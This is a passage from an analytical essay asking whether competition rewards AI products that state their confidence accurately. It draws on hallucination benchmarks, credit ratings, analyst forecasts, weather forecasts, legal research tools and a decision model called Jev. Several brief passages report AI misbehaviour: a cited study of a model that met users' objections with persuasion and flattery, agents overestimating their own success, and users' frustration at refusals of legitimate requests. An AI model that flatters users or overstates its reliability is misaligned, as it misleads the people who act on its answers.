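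The index gives providers a reason to reduce hallucinations. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* assigns 10% of the total to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucinations. At those weights, Carbon gets about 10.3 points from the benchmark and Fable 5.1 about 8.4. If all 15% went to accuracy, Fable 5.1 would lead by 10.2 to 8.8. Argon and GPT-6 Astra were only one point ahead of another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, so a 5% weight can change the order of close rivals.

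Providers have an incentive to game a benchmark when a high score is valuable, but their models don't appear to have memorised this one. Across 86 models, the average score on the questions that Artificial Analysis publishes differed by only 0.2 points from the average on those it keeps private. However, the index barely rewards a model like Fable 5.1 for knowing more. If it turned one abstention in every 100 questions into a right answer, its accuracy would rise by a point, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from about 69% to 71%, because its 22 wrong answers would be a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. The two changes almost cancel out in the index.

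Providers are selective about which tests they publicise. Werth's *Google refuses to disclose Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucination rates, raising transparency concerns* criticised Google for withholding the kind of figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish. A summary of the article gives no reason for the refusal. But if providers reveal a rate only when it is flattering, buyers should treat a missing rate as a bad sign.

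Google DeepMind has since published a test on which its own models and its rivals' all fall short. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gave 18 models questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated attempts and closely related questions. A buyer who tries a product once on an easy task will therefore tend to overrate the product. The benchmark measures consistency, though, and a model could fail it while reporting its uncertainty accurately.

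AA-Omniscience doesn't measure stated confidence either. It records only whether an answer was right, wrong, partly right or missing. A provider can therefore climb the ranking by teaching its model when not to answer, while the model states its remaining answers as confidently as before. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a model scores best by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. A buyer with the 80% threshold would lose money on average by acting on answers whose chance of being right is between 50% and 80%, and she can't tell which answers those are unless the model reports its confidence accurately.

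## Field evidence from analysts, credit ratings and weather forecasts

Credit rating agencies grade borrowers, stock analysts forecast company earnings, and weather services state the chance of rain. Researchers have compared large numbers of these judgments with what happened later. For ratings and earnings forecasts, they have also studied what changed when a competitor entered or left the market.

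| | Who pays | Who bears the error | When the error shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings | The company that issues the bond | Investors who own the bond | Often years later, and only if the company defaults |
| Earnings forecasts | Investors, through trading commissions, and companies that buy other services from the analyst's employer | Investors who trade on the forecast | When the company reports its earnings, usually within about a year |
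| Rain probabilities | Nobody directly, since the public gets the forecast free | People who get wet, or who cancel plans for nothing | Within hours or days |

### A third rating agency

Bond ratings run from AAA, the safest, down to D, for a borrower in default. Ratings of BBB− or higher count as investment grade, and many pension funds can't hold bonds rated lower. Rating agencies once charged the investors who read their ratings, but switched to charging bond issuers in the early 1970s. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, note that the switch coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, which made it harder to stop readers from sharing the ratings.

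Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated credit ratings until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could test whether Moody's and S&P changed their ratings more where Fitch grew more.

They found that ratings rose with competition. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), about one company in five had a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−. The figure was one in nine when they compared each company with itself over time and allowed for changes in its accounts. The effect was larger for companies with heavy debts, which have the most to gain from a good rating. Ratings also became a weaker guide to bond yields, the returns investors demand. The link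 was about a third weaker in industries where Fitch's share was 31% than in those where it was 13%.

Becker and Milbourn report how many times more likely companies rated below investment grade were to default within three years than investment-grade companies. The default rates in the table are calculated from those ratios and their published coefficients.

| Fitch's share | Defaults, investment grade | Defaults, below investment grade | Ratio |
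|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 0.3% | 2.4% | 7.7 |
| 31% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.2 |

Most of the fall in the ratio comes from the companies with poor ratings, which defaulted less often where Fitch was strong. Inflated ratings alone would not produce that, because moving the best of the weak companies up to investment grade leaves the riskier ones behind and should raise the default rate in both groups. This simple comparison also ignores the state of the economy. When Becker and Milbourn allowed for the year, the industry and the companies' accounts, ratings still lost almost two thirds of their power to predict default, although the sample contained only 186 defaults. The ratings probably became less informative, but the default figures are weaker evidence that they became too favourable.

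Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation is that an agency has less reason to protect its reputation when it expects rivals to take its future business. Slow feedback makes this worse, because many bonds get their first rating 10 or even 20 years before they mature. Defaults are also rare, so an investor would need to follow more than 15,000 companies in each group for three years to reliably distinguish a default rate of 0.3% from one of 0.5%.

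The study's main weakness is that Fitch did not enter industries at random. Becker and Milbourn show that Fitch's growth was unrelated to an industry's borrowing or profits. They also repeated the analysis using only the growth predictable from Fitch's 1995 market shares. The estimated effect on ratings was then about two to 15 times as large, but they advise against reading much into its size. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) retested the result with other controls for why Fitch's share differed between industries, and found no evidence that competition had inflated ratings.

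Evidence from other ratings markets doesn't settle the dispute. Becker and Milbourn cite work by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, who found that insurance companies' ratings became more informative when S&P entered a market that one agency had held. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined government bonds between 2000 and 2016 and found that ratings from S&P and Moody's were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. DBRS seems to have rated leniently to win business, and pressure from regulators weakened any such tendency.

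### Issuers who shop for ratings

A market can also mislead investors when every agency is honest. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models agencies that may understate risk to attract business, issuers that buy only the most favourable ratings, and some investors who take ratings at face value. In an earlier version of the model, two agencies serve investors worse than one does, even if both follow the same rating policy as the single agency.

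A simple example shows how ratings shopping can make investors overconfident. Suppose half of all new bonds are sound, and each agency independently judges a bond correctly 80% of the time. With one agency, 80% of the bonds that get a favourable rating are sound. With two, the issuer can hide an unfavourable rating and publish only a favourable one. A sound bond then gets at least one favourable rating 96% of the time and an unsound one 36% of the time, so only 73% of the bonds with a published favourable rating are sound. Investors who still assume the figure is 80% are overconfident by seven points. The arithmetic resembles that of a buyer choosing the most confident of several AI answers, except that with bonds the issuer chooses, not the investor.

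Bolton and colleagues find that agencies inflate their ratings more when more investors are trusting, or when the agencies lose less from a damaged reputation. They expect both conditions in booms. They propose requiring issuers to pay before they learn the rating, and requiring agencies to publish every rating they produce. In the example, publication would reveal which bonds received one favourable and one unfavourable rating, and such bonds are sound only half the time.

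Ratings shopping can't easily explain Becker and Milbourn's results, because Moody's and S&P rate almost all US corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays. Shopping matters more for complex products such as mortgage-backed securities, where an issuer can avoid a rating by withholding information. Companies could also shop among AI products, for example by asking three of them whether a tax scheme is legal and showing investors only an answer that it is.

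### When a stock loses an analyst

Stock analysts tend to overestimate company earnings, partly because companies prefer flattering forecasts and may reward the analyst's employer with investment banking work. Hong and Kacperczyk, in *Competition and Bias* (2010), measured how competition affects this optimism by studying 15 mergers between brokerage firms from 1980 to 2005. If both firms had an analyst on the same stock, the merged firm usually kept only one, so the stock lost an analyst for reasons unrelated to its prospects.

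Hong and Kacperczyk compared each affected stock with similar unaffected stocks in the years before and after the merger. They measured optimism as the forecast minus actual earnings per share, divided by the share price a year earlier. On a $100 share, forecasts were about $2.79 too high on average, and losing one analyst out of about 21 added another 13 cents. Optimism increased by 11 cents among analysts at firms outside the merger, so the merging firms' dismissal of less optimistic analysts can't explain the whole increase.

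The effect depended heavily on how many analysts a stock had to begin with.

| Analysts before the merger | Added optimism on a $100 share |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | $0.78 |
| 6 to 20 | $0.17 |
| More than 20 | $0.03 (not significant) |

Hong and Kacperczyk's explanation is that a single independent analyst can keep the others honest. If each analyst has a 10% chance of being someone the company can't influence, a group of five has a 41% chance of including at least one independent analyst, and losing one member cuts that to 34%. With 21 analysts, losing one cuts the chance only from 89% to 88%. Their example is Meredith Whitney, a little-known analyst at a smaller firm, who warned in October 2007 that Citibank might go bankrupt. More than 20 analysts covered the bank, and after her report others published the same bad news. Whitney became famous enough to start her own business.

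The merger study is better evidence about competition than the ratings study, because mergers come closer to a random change in the number of rivals. The average effect is small and only marginally significant, though optimism rose in 12 of the 15 mergers. In a simple comparison of stocks with many and few analysts, the effect is two cents at most, probably because analysts prefer to cover companies they already like.

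### Careers that reward optimism

Brokerage firms reward optimism even though analysts compete with one another. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, tracked the moves of about 12,000 analysts between more and less prestigious firms from 1983 to 2000. Extremely accurate analysts were 52% more likely than others to move up, and extremely inaccurate ones were 62% more likely to move down. But among equally accurate analysts, those who often forecast above the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down.

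Accuracy mattered less and optimism mattered more for analysts covering companies whose shares their employer had helped to sell. The same shift took place across the industry during the late-1990s stock market boom. Hong and Kubik describe how Merrill Lynch's technology analyst, Jonathan Cohen, couldn't accept the projections that companies' managers were giving and left the firm. Merrill Lynch then hired Henry Blodget, who was happy to follow them.

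This evidence comes closest to market selection of any in the three markets, but the employer does the selecting, not the investor who uses the forecast. An AI provider choosing which version of a model to release is in a similar position to the employer.

Competition seems to weaken the reward for optimism. Hong and Kacperczyk found that optimism improved an analyst's chances of promotion more when few others covered the same stocks. They estimate that the benefit disappears at about 24 analysts per stock.

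Rules that separate analysts from investment bankers may not be enough to end the bias. US regulators imposed such rules on large brokerages in the Global Settlement of 2003. *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts* studied analysts who forecast the earnings of banks that might hire them. Their first forecast of the year for such a bank was relatively optimistic and their last relatively pessimistic, which gives the bank an easy target to beat. This pattern became stronger after the settlement, and the more biased analysts were more likely to move to a bank with a better reputation. Ke and Yu (2006) found that the rewards for biased forecasts were similar at brokerages with and without investment banking business. They suggest that analysts bias their forecasts to please managers and get better access to private information.

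### Why competition had opposite effects

Becker and Milbourn argue that competition made credit ratings worse, whereas Hong and Kacperczyk found that it made analysts' earnings forecasts less biased. Becker and Milbourn point to two differences between the markets. Investors pay indirectly for the analysts' work they use, while issuers pay for their own ratings, and analysts' mistakes come to light much sooner than rating agencies' do.

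Who pays probably matters more. If slow feedback made competition harmful, losing a rival should have done least damage to the forecasts that take longest to check. Hong and Kacperczyk found the opposite. Relative to the usual spread of forecasts, the loss of one analyst raised predictions of long-term growth about twice as much as predictions of the current year's earnings. They think these forecasts may respond more to competition because they are harder to verify. (They couldn't compare the growth forecasts with actual growth, so part of the rise might not have been bias.)

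An analyst who disagrees with the consensus can win investors' business, as Whitney did, but a strict rating agency has no comparable customers. A passage reprinted in Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* says that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends". The agency's fees come from issuers, who want high ratings, and even investors may dislike a downgrade if they already own the bond.

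This explanation is tentative because there are only two markets to compare. Gaining a third large agency is also different from losing one analyst among 21, and the improvement in insurers' ratings suggests that the starting number of competitors matters.

A person who pays for an AI product and acts on its answers resembles an investor who uses an analyst's forecast. Competition should help this buyer if at least one provider is candid and the buyer notices when products disagree. An AI product resembles a credit rating when the customer wants to use it to persuade somebody else. For example, a borrower might pay for an AI valuation and show it to a bank. More competition could then lead to more flattering valuations. Hong and Kacperczyk also mention a theory in which competition fails to reduce bias because the audience wants to hear what it already believes. In that case the paying customer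 is also the one misled, and a candid provider may gain nothing.

### Optimism and overconfidence

The analyst studies measure bias in one direction, which differs from overconfidence. If an analyst forecasts earnings of $2.10 a share and the company earns $2.00, she was too optimistic, but the forecast alone doesn't show how sure she was. She might have thought anything between $1.50 and $2.70 was plausible. To test her for overconfidence, researchers would need ranges or probabilities from her that they could compare with results.

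Analysts' careers also don't reward boldness in general. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for forecasts far from the consensus, even after controlling for accuracy. An inexperienced analyst might be safest forecasting slightly above the consensus, which is optimistic but not bold.

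A steady bias can even be useful, because investors can correct for it. An investor who knows that a forecast is always five cents too low can add five cents. According to *Analyst Forecast Consistency*, some analysts deliberately forecast too low to make their errors more consistent, and analysts with consistent errors are less likely to be demoted. Consistency benefits analysts more when more of the investors are institutions, which are better placed to make such corrections.

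Ratings are closer to statements of confidence, since a high rating implies that default is unlikely. But agencies don't assign each grade a fixed probability of default, and Becker and Milbourn think agencies avoid raising and lowering every rating with the economy. More defaults among BBB companies could therefore mean that the agencies had become overconfident or that there was a recession.

### Rain forecasts

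*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) tested the calibration of 169,163 rain forecasts for 42 US locations over 14 months, using hourly rainfall records. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but low ones greatly overstated the chance of rain. When The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain later that day, it rained only 5.5% of the time.

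The forecasts exaggerated the chance of rain, which made them underconfident about dry weather. A 20% chance of rain means an 80% chance of dry weather, but it stayed dry 94.5% of the time. This error still costs money. Suppose a stallholder can pay $10 a day for a cover that prevents $100 of damage if it rains, so using it is worthwhile when the chance of rain exceeds 10%. Over 100 days with a 20% forecast, she would spend $1,000 to avoid about $550 of damage.

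Bickel and Kim suggest that the company's forecasts overstated the chance of rain because of how they were produced, whereas a popular explanation is that people resent unexpected rain more than unexpected sunshine. The company's forecasters didn't set the probability directly. They changed the description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a computer program adjusted the number to match. They rarely changed forecasts made more than six days ahead, and those purely automatic forecasts also had faults. Of 16,815 forecasts made eight days ahead, only 95 gave a 50% chance of rain, while 4,082 gave 60%. An AI product could likewise state the wrong confidence because of how its provider converts the model's probabilities into words, without any pressure from customers.

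*Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) later examined almost 13 million forecasts from the US National Weather Service and two companies, The Weather Channel and CustomWeather. Its results for The Weather Channel in the East North Central, Central, Southeast and West regions combine forecasts for up to nine days ahead. The table shows how often it rained after each forecast.

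| Stated chance of rain | East North Central | Central | Southeast | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 9% | 7% | 4% |
| 20% | 14% | 18% | 17% | 16% |
| 60% | 39% | 44% | 48% | 46% |
| 100% | 77% | 93% | 95% | 97% |

Here, forecasts of 0% and 100% were both overconfident, since rain sometimes fell after a 0% forecast and sometimes didn't after a 100% one. The 0% forecasts were least reliable when made many days ahead. In the East North Central region, it rained on 21% of the days that The Weather Channel had given a 0% chance of rain nine days earlier, almost as often as on days it had given a 30% chance equally early (22%).

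Daily feedback evidently did not remove these errors. The same-day error at 20% was large enough that a viewer in one city could have detected it from about 45 such forecasts, or roughly six months of records, but few viewers keep such records. Neither study tested whether competition made the forecasts better or worse. For AI products, the weather evidence therefore shows that a popular product can remain miscalibrated despite quick, free feedback, but not that the market selects for miscalibration.

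Public scores can help viewers compare weather forecasters, but they may not measure calibration. ForecastAdvisor's *Independent accuracy tracking* has compared weather services since 2004 and updates its results daily. It scores rain forecasts by the percentage that were correct, so, like a right-or-wrong AI benchmark, it may miss differences in stated confidence. Even fuller comparisons may not show which forecaster is best. *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (Brooks, Witt and Eilts, 1997) compared about a year of forecasts from the National Weather Service and the main media outlets in Oklahoma City and found no clear answer.

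## Deployed AI products, by how soon errors come to light

Errors in AI products can take anywhere from seconds to decades to come to light. A programmer can learn almost at once that AI-written code fails a test. A lawyer may learn weeks later from opposing counsel that a case the AI cited doesn't exist. Someone who follows an AI's retirement plan may not find out how good it was until old age.

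The cost of checking matters as well as the delay. Suppose the earlier buyer, who gains $10 by acting on a right answer and loses $40 by acting on a wrong one, can pay to check each answer before acting. The product is right 70% of the time, but its stated confidence is 90%. If she believes the 90%, she expects errors to cost her $4 per answer, so she checks only when a check costs less than that. If she knows the true figure, checking is worthwhile if it costs less than $7.

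| Cost of a check | Result per 100 answers if she believes 90% | Result if she knows it is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $600 gain | $600 gain |
| $5 | $500 loss | $200 gain |
| $8 | $500 loss | $0 (she doesn't use the product) |

When checks are cheap, the exaggeration does no harm, but the buyer also has no reason to pay extra for a calibrated product. Calibration is worth most to her when a check costs $5, because it then leads her to check answers she would otherwise have trusted.

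### Code that tests can run

Code is usually close to the top row. A failed test shows up quickly and is easy to trace to whoever wrote the code, so the AI's stated confidence hardly matters. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) counts code among the tasks that suit existing language models when software can check the result easily, because the models can keep trying until something works. But tests only catch problems that somebody thought to test for. A security hole may stay hidden for months, and by then several people may have changed the code.

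Technical users seem willing to change products. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed 388 users of AI chat products in late 2025, mostly through technology forums and professional networks. Users rated Claude 4.00 out of 5 for technical and analytical tasks, ChatGPT 3.65 and Gemini 3.19. Only Claude's lead over Gemini was statistically significant. Of 45 Claude users, 14 had switched from another main product, 11 of them from ChatGPT. Awan and colleagues also cite a mid-2025 survey of 150 technical leaders by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which found that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had overtaken OpenAI in market share among businesses. (Menlo is an investor in Anthropic.)

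One would expect this if buyers rewarded products for doing technical work well, but it doesn't show that buyers rewarded them for predicting when they would fail. Some of the agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested greatly overestimated their own success rates, so quick feedback has not reliably led to products that accurately predict their own performance.

### Legal research tools sold as "hallucination-free"

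Legal citations are harder to check than code. An opponent can discover in minutes that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real case to see that it doesn't support the argument. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, somebody had cited a real authority for something it didn't support. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, mentions a subtler kind of error, arguments that "quietly hurt the client", which an opponent has no reason to point out.

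LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. Both began selling AI research tools in late 2023. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said the company's method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". The method, retrieval-augmented generation, searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model, which bases its answer on them.

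Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* with 202 legal questions. They registered the questions publicly beforehand so that they couldn't pick ones that made the tools look bad. The set consisted of 80 general research questions, 70 about particular places or recent changes in the law, 30 about simple facts and 22 that contained a false premise. They graded every answer by hand, counting it as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no proper citation. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

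| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, which had no legal database to search. But the buyer who loses $40 on a wrong answer would still have lost about $30 per 100 questions if she had used the best of them, Lexis+ AI, and acted on every complete answer without checking.

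Ask Practical Law AI shows that frequent abstention doesn't guarantee reliable answers. It left most questions without a complete answer, yet nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated. It searched only a library of practice guides, so its abstentions probably came from gaps in the library more than from low confidence in particular answers.

Many of the errors looked convincing. Westlaw's tool generated a statement that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court, which is impossible on a question of federal law. When asked about notable opinions by a judge who never existed, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case by somebody else. LexisNexis's promise was therefore true only in that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues also noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes relied on an overruled case without citing it, so the statements most likely to be false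 were the hardest to check.

### What the vendors said

The first version of the study tested only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. Critics quoted by LawNext (2024) said this was the wrong product to test, and Thomson Reuters replied that it had built the tool to decline questions outside its library. Magesh and colleagues said the company had refused three requests for access to Westlaw's tool. They added that tool once they had access, and it had the highest hallucination rate of the three legal research tools.

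In its second reply, Thomson Reuters said that its own tests, in which two lawyers graded each answer, showed about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions customers ask. It suggested that the researchers had included types of questions that the company rarely or never saw. If the buyer in the example acted on every complete answer without checking it, she would gain $500 per 100 questions at 90% accuracy (counting the other 10% as wrong) but lose $900 at the rates in the table. The company pointed out that the tool's home page warned of occasional inaccuracies. Such a warning is accurate about the answers overall but doesn't help a lawyer decide which ones to check.

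LexisNexis told Legal Dive that its own data suggested a "much lower" hallucination rate and that an upgrade released in late April had fixed many of the problems. It also used the study as advertising, announcing that its product gave accurate answers more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI, while telling customers that "our promise to you is not perfection". Independent testing thus gave the vendor with the better result a selling point, and may have encouraged it to describe its promise more carefully. But LexisNexis was competing on error rates, and Magesh and colleagues didn't measure whether any of the tools sounded less certain when they were wrong.

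### Later tests

LLRX (2026) cautions that the study behind the 2024 figures predates LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and the CoCounsel product that Thomson Reuters released in August 2025.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) did test Protégé, but on a different task. Both companies advertise AI tools that compare laws across all 50 US states. The researchers asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance and checked the answers against a list compiled by government lawyers. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and LexisNexis's 64%. Answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50%.

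The two tools failed in opposite ways. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the provisions on the official list, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. LexisNexis's tool found only 29% of the provisions. A lawyer who sees a state missing from such a survey will probably conclude that the state has no such law, so an omission can mislead as much as a false statement.

These scores may be somewhat too low. The official list had gaps, and correcting for them raised the accuracy of the researchers' own tool from 83% to 92%. The researchers didn't make the same full correction for the commercial tools. They also had to shorten the background they gave with each question to fit Westlaw's 300-character limit.

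In a more favourable test reported by LawNext (2025), the testing company Vals AI put about 200 legal research questions to three smaller legal products and ChatGPT. All four scored between 79% and 81% for accuracy, compared with 71% for a group of lawyers. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, the two biggest brands, didn't take part, so buyers couldn't use the test to compare them. A third large provider, vLex, withdrew before publication. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that Thomson Reuters had taken part in an earlier Vals test of other legal tasks, so the company doesn't avoid all outside testing.

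### Whether lawyers moved

Publicity about errors has not stopped lawyers from using AI. Hicks cites a summer 2026 survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Another survey found that most legal professionals use general-purpose AI tools at work. In the 2024 tests, a general-purpose model hallucinated more than the specialised tools, so lawyers don't seem to limit themselves to the tools with the best record.

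They may have good reasons. Thomson Reuters says that customers who tried its tool before release were enthusiastic even when they found mistakes, because it saved them hours. This is a vendor's account of its own customers, but it fits the first row of the table of checking costs. A lawyer who was going to read the cited cases anyway loses little when the tool is wrong, but lawyers who skip the reading put themselves and their clients at risk.

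### Everyday questions

People who ask a chatbot about the news may never learn that an answer was wrong. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes interviews with 20 people who use AI to find news. All preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher, although they knew its answers weren't perfect. A separate study of 53 people found a similar preference for chatbots, which let users tailor information to what they wanted to know. Both samples are too small to represent all news readers.

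These users accepted errors in exchange for convenience, but knowing that a chatbot is sometimes wrong isn't enough to spot its errors. Some looked for a familiar name among the citations, often without clicking on it. One reasoned that if he could trust CNN, he could trust an AI that cited it. But many turned to established news outlets for important stories, which limits the harm.

Awan and colleagues' survey gives a rough idea of how much hallucination bothers users. Of 170 people who described their biggest frustration, 38 (22%) mentioned hallucination, more than any other problem. Censorship, including refusals of legitimate requests, came second with 26 (15%). The survey doesn't show how many users would object to "I don't know", because refusing to write a violent scene, for example, is different from admitting ignorance, although Awan and colleagues treat hallucination and censorship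 as opposite sides of one trade-off.

Only 9% of respondents named better factual accuracy when asked what they most wanted from their preferred product. Image and video generation (16%) and long-term memory (12%) were the most common answers. People can complain about hallucination more than anything else and still choose a product mainly for other reasons.

### Medical notes and long-range advice

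Medical errors can take longer to surface, and it may be unclear who caused them. AI scribes, which write up a doctor's conversation with a patient, are spreading quickly. The Axios article *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Yale study in which first-year medical students revised their notes with the help of AI drafts. The quality of the students' notes generally held up, but the drafts often omitted important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted. Two thirds of the students still found the drafts helpful.

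This kind of omission is hard to notice because nothing on the page is false. A later doctor might ask the patient again. If she doesn't and the treatment goes wrong, the missing detail is only one of many possible causes. Axios also cites a March 2026 paper on service workers who failed to check AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Feedback on mistakes can therefore be slow even when the information needed to spot them is available.

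Long-range advice is even harder to check. Suppose an AI product gives a retirement plan a 90% chance of lasting when the true chance is 70%. The customer sees one outcome, decades later, and the plan will probably work anyway. If it fails, she can't tell whether the estimate was too high or she was unlucky. A provider could pool thousands of customers' results, but by the time they came in, the product would be long out of date.

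Asking an AI to check its own output may not help. Axios describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged AI output they believed was wrong. The more they objected, the more the model responded with persuasion, sometimes including flattery.

### Would users desert a chatbot that abstained?

Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued in The Conversation in September 2025 that OpenAI's proposed remedy for hallucination would ruin ChatGPT. If it answered "I don't know" to even 30% of questions, he wrote, users accustomed to confident answers would quickly leave. In a Salt Lake City air-quality project, he had seen people engage less with displays that flagged uncertain readings than with confident ones, even when the confident ones were wrong. Xing added that estimating uncertainty takes extra computing power, which is hard to justify for a cheap consumer service.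 He thought businesses using AI for finance, medicine or chip design would accept the added cost and the unanswered questions because their errors are expensive.

The 30% figure is probably too high for everyday use. Xing took it from Kalai and colleagues' analysis of uncertain facts in training data. But many people use chatbots to draft emails or explain well-known ideas, and seldom ask for a stranger's birthday. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it abstained on about half of SimpleQA's questions, which are unusually hard. An ordinary user would see far fewer abstentions.

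Evidence on how people react to abstention is mixed. Nahar and colleagues' participants seemed to tolerate occasional refusals, but the AI refused at most 22% of their questions, compared with Xing's 30%. The interviewed news readers kept using products they knew to be unreliable, which supports Xing in another way. A consumer provider may lose few customers by guessing, even if it would also lose few by abstaining.

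Business buyers don't always prefer caution either. Many lawyers use general-purpose chatbots, even though legal errors can be very expensive. Thomson Reuters sold a tool that declined off-topic questions, but it offered the tool on the Westlaw platform, so the tool's survival is little evidence of whether customers would have chosen it separately.

### A product sold on its confidence scores

The best test of Xing's claim about businesses is Jev, a model that the start-up TypeSafe launched in September 2026. A program sends Jev some information and a question with a fixed set of possible answers, and Jev returns a decision with a probability. It can't write text. Almeida, TypeSafe's founder, advertises these probabilities as calibrated and says ordinary chat models tend to be overconfident. He argues that a business can't automate a task with a model that is right 95% of the time if the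 business can't tell which answers are in the other 5%.

*TypeSafe Jev* (Constantin, 2026) reports that within 24 hours the model had reached 13% of the paying teams on Vercel, a platform for building web applications, faster than any earlier model there. Demir reports that 2,170 public software projects used it by late September. Perplexity, Liquid AI and OpenAI now offer similar "decision models".

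This shows that a product can advertise its uncertainty and still attract business customers, though calibration may not be what attracted them. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, compared with $0.20 to $10 for the language models in TypeSafe's comparison, and it usually responds in under half a second. Trying a cheap new model for a day is also a much smaller commitment than relying on it.

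Jev's low price weakens Xing's point about cost, at least for questions with a fixed list of answers. Demir tested four decision models and six ordinary language models on 5,314 questions about what a cited case had decided. The best decision model was right 88.1% of the time and the best language model 88.2%, but the language model cost about 55 times as much.

Demir then removed the correct answer from 1,670 of the questions and added the option "none of these" to every question. Where the correct answer was missing, Jev wrongly picked one of the remaining cases 30% of the time, and the best language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did so 38% of the time. But Jev also chose "none" on 26% of the questions that did have a correct answer, while every language model did so on fewer than 8%. At these rates, Jev gave about 130 fewer wrong citations than Gemini but abstained unnecessarily at least 660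 more times. Setting aside wrong picks on the other questions, a lawyer would prefer Jev only if a wrong citation was worse than about five unnecessary lookups.

### Is the calibrated product calibrated?

Jev may be less well calibrated than advertised. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) asked Jev to sort messages into 77 categories. Answers Jev gave a probability of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but those it gave a probability between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. Islam reduced the calibration error by a third with a simple adjustment based on 50 labelled messages.

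Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, argues that no such product can be calibrated for every customer. Suppose a model assumes that half of all emails are spam and gives one email a 70% chance of being spam. At a company where only 20% of emails are spam, the same evidence implies a chance of about 37%. Unless something in the input reveals the difference, the model will give both companies the same number and be wrong for at least one of them.

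Customers therefore have to test the probabilities on their own data, which is easy for this kind of product. Islam ran the test about two weeks after launch and spent $0.094 on it. Magesh and colleagues needed legal experts to grade about 800 open-ended answers, and published their first results more than six months after Lexis+ AI went on sale. If customers check, an exaggerated claim of calibration should be easier to expose than an exaggerated claim of "hallucination-free" legal research.

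### Price, speed, bundling and brand

None of these surveys or adoption figures links market share to calibration. Awan and colleagues asked users to rate nine reasons for choosing a product, including answer quality, speed and value for money, but not whether it was honest about its uncertainty. They also asked paying customers how they would react to a 25% price increase, but not how they would react if the product made more confident mistakes. Of 69 ChatGPT subscribers, 20% said they would switch to a competitor after the price increase and 15% said they would stop using AI tools.

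Even sales data that included calibration could be misleading. A new model is often both more capable and better calibrated than the one it replaces, so a rise in sales might have nothing to do with calibration. Lawyers may use a research tool because it comes with a database their firm already pays for. Habit also matters. People whose first AI product was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5, while those who started with something else rated it 2.82. Part of that gap may reflect brand loyalty, and part may be because dissatisfied people are more likely to look for alternatives.

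Switching figures can also miss changes in how people use each product. In Awan and colleagues' survey, 82% of respondents used at least two AI products. Someone who stops trusting one product for medical questions can ask another without cancelling a subscription, so the first provider would lose usage but keep the customer.

A provider could settle much of this by experiment. It could offer the same model at the same price to two random groups of customers, let the model express its doubts to only one group, and compare cancellation rates. If about 5% of customers normally cancel each month, detecting a difference of half a percentage point would take roughly 29,000 customers per group, a small number for a large provider. The experiment would also have to run long enough for customers to discover the errors, which might take a few months for everyday questions but could take years for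 contracts or medical advice.

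## Liability, insurance and contracts

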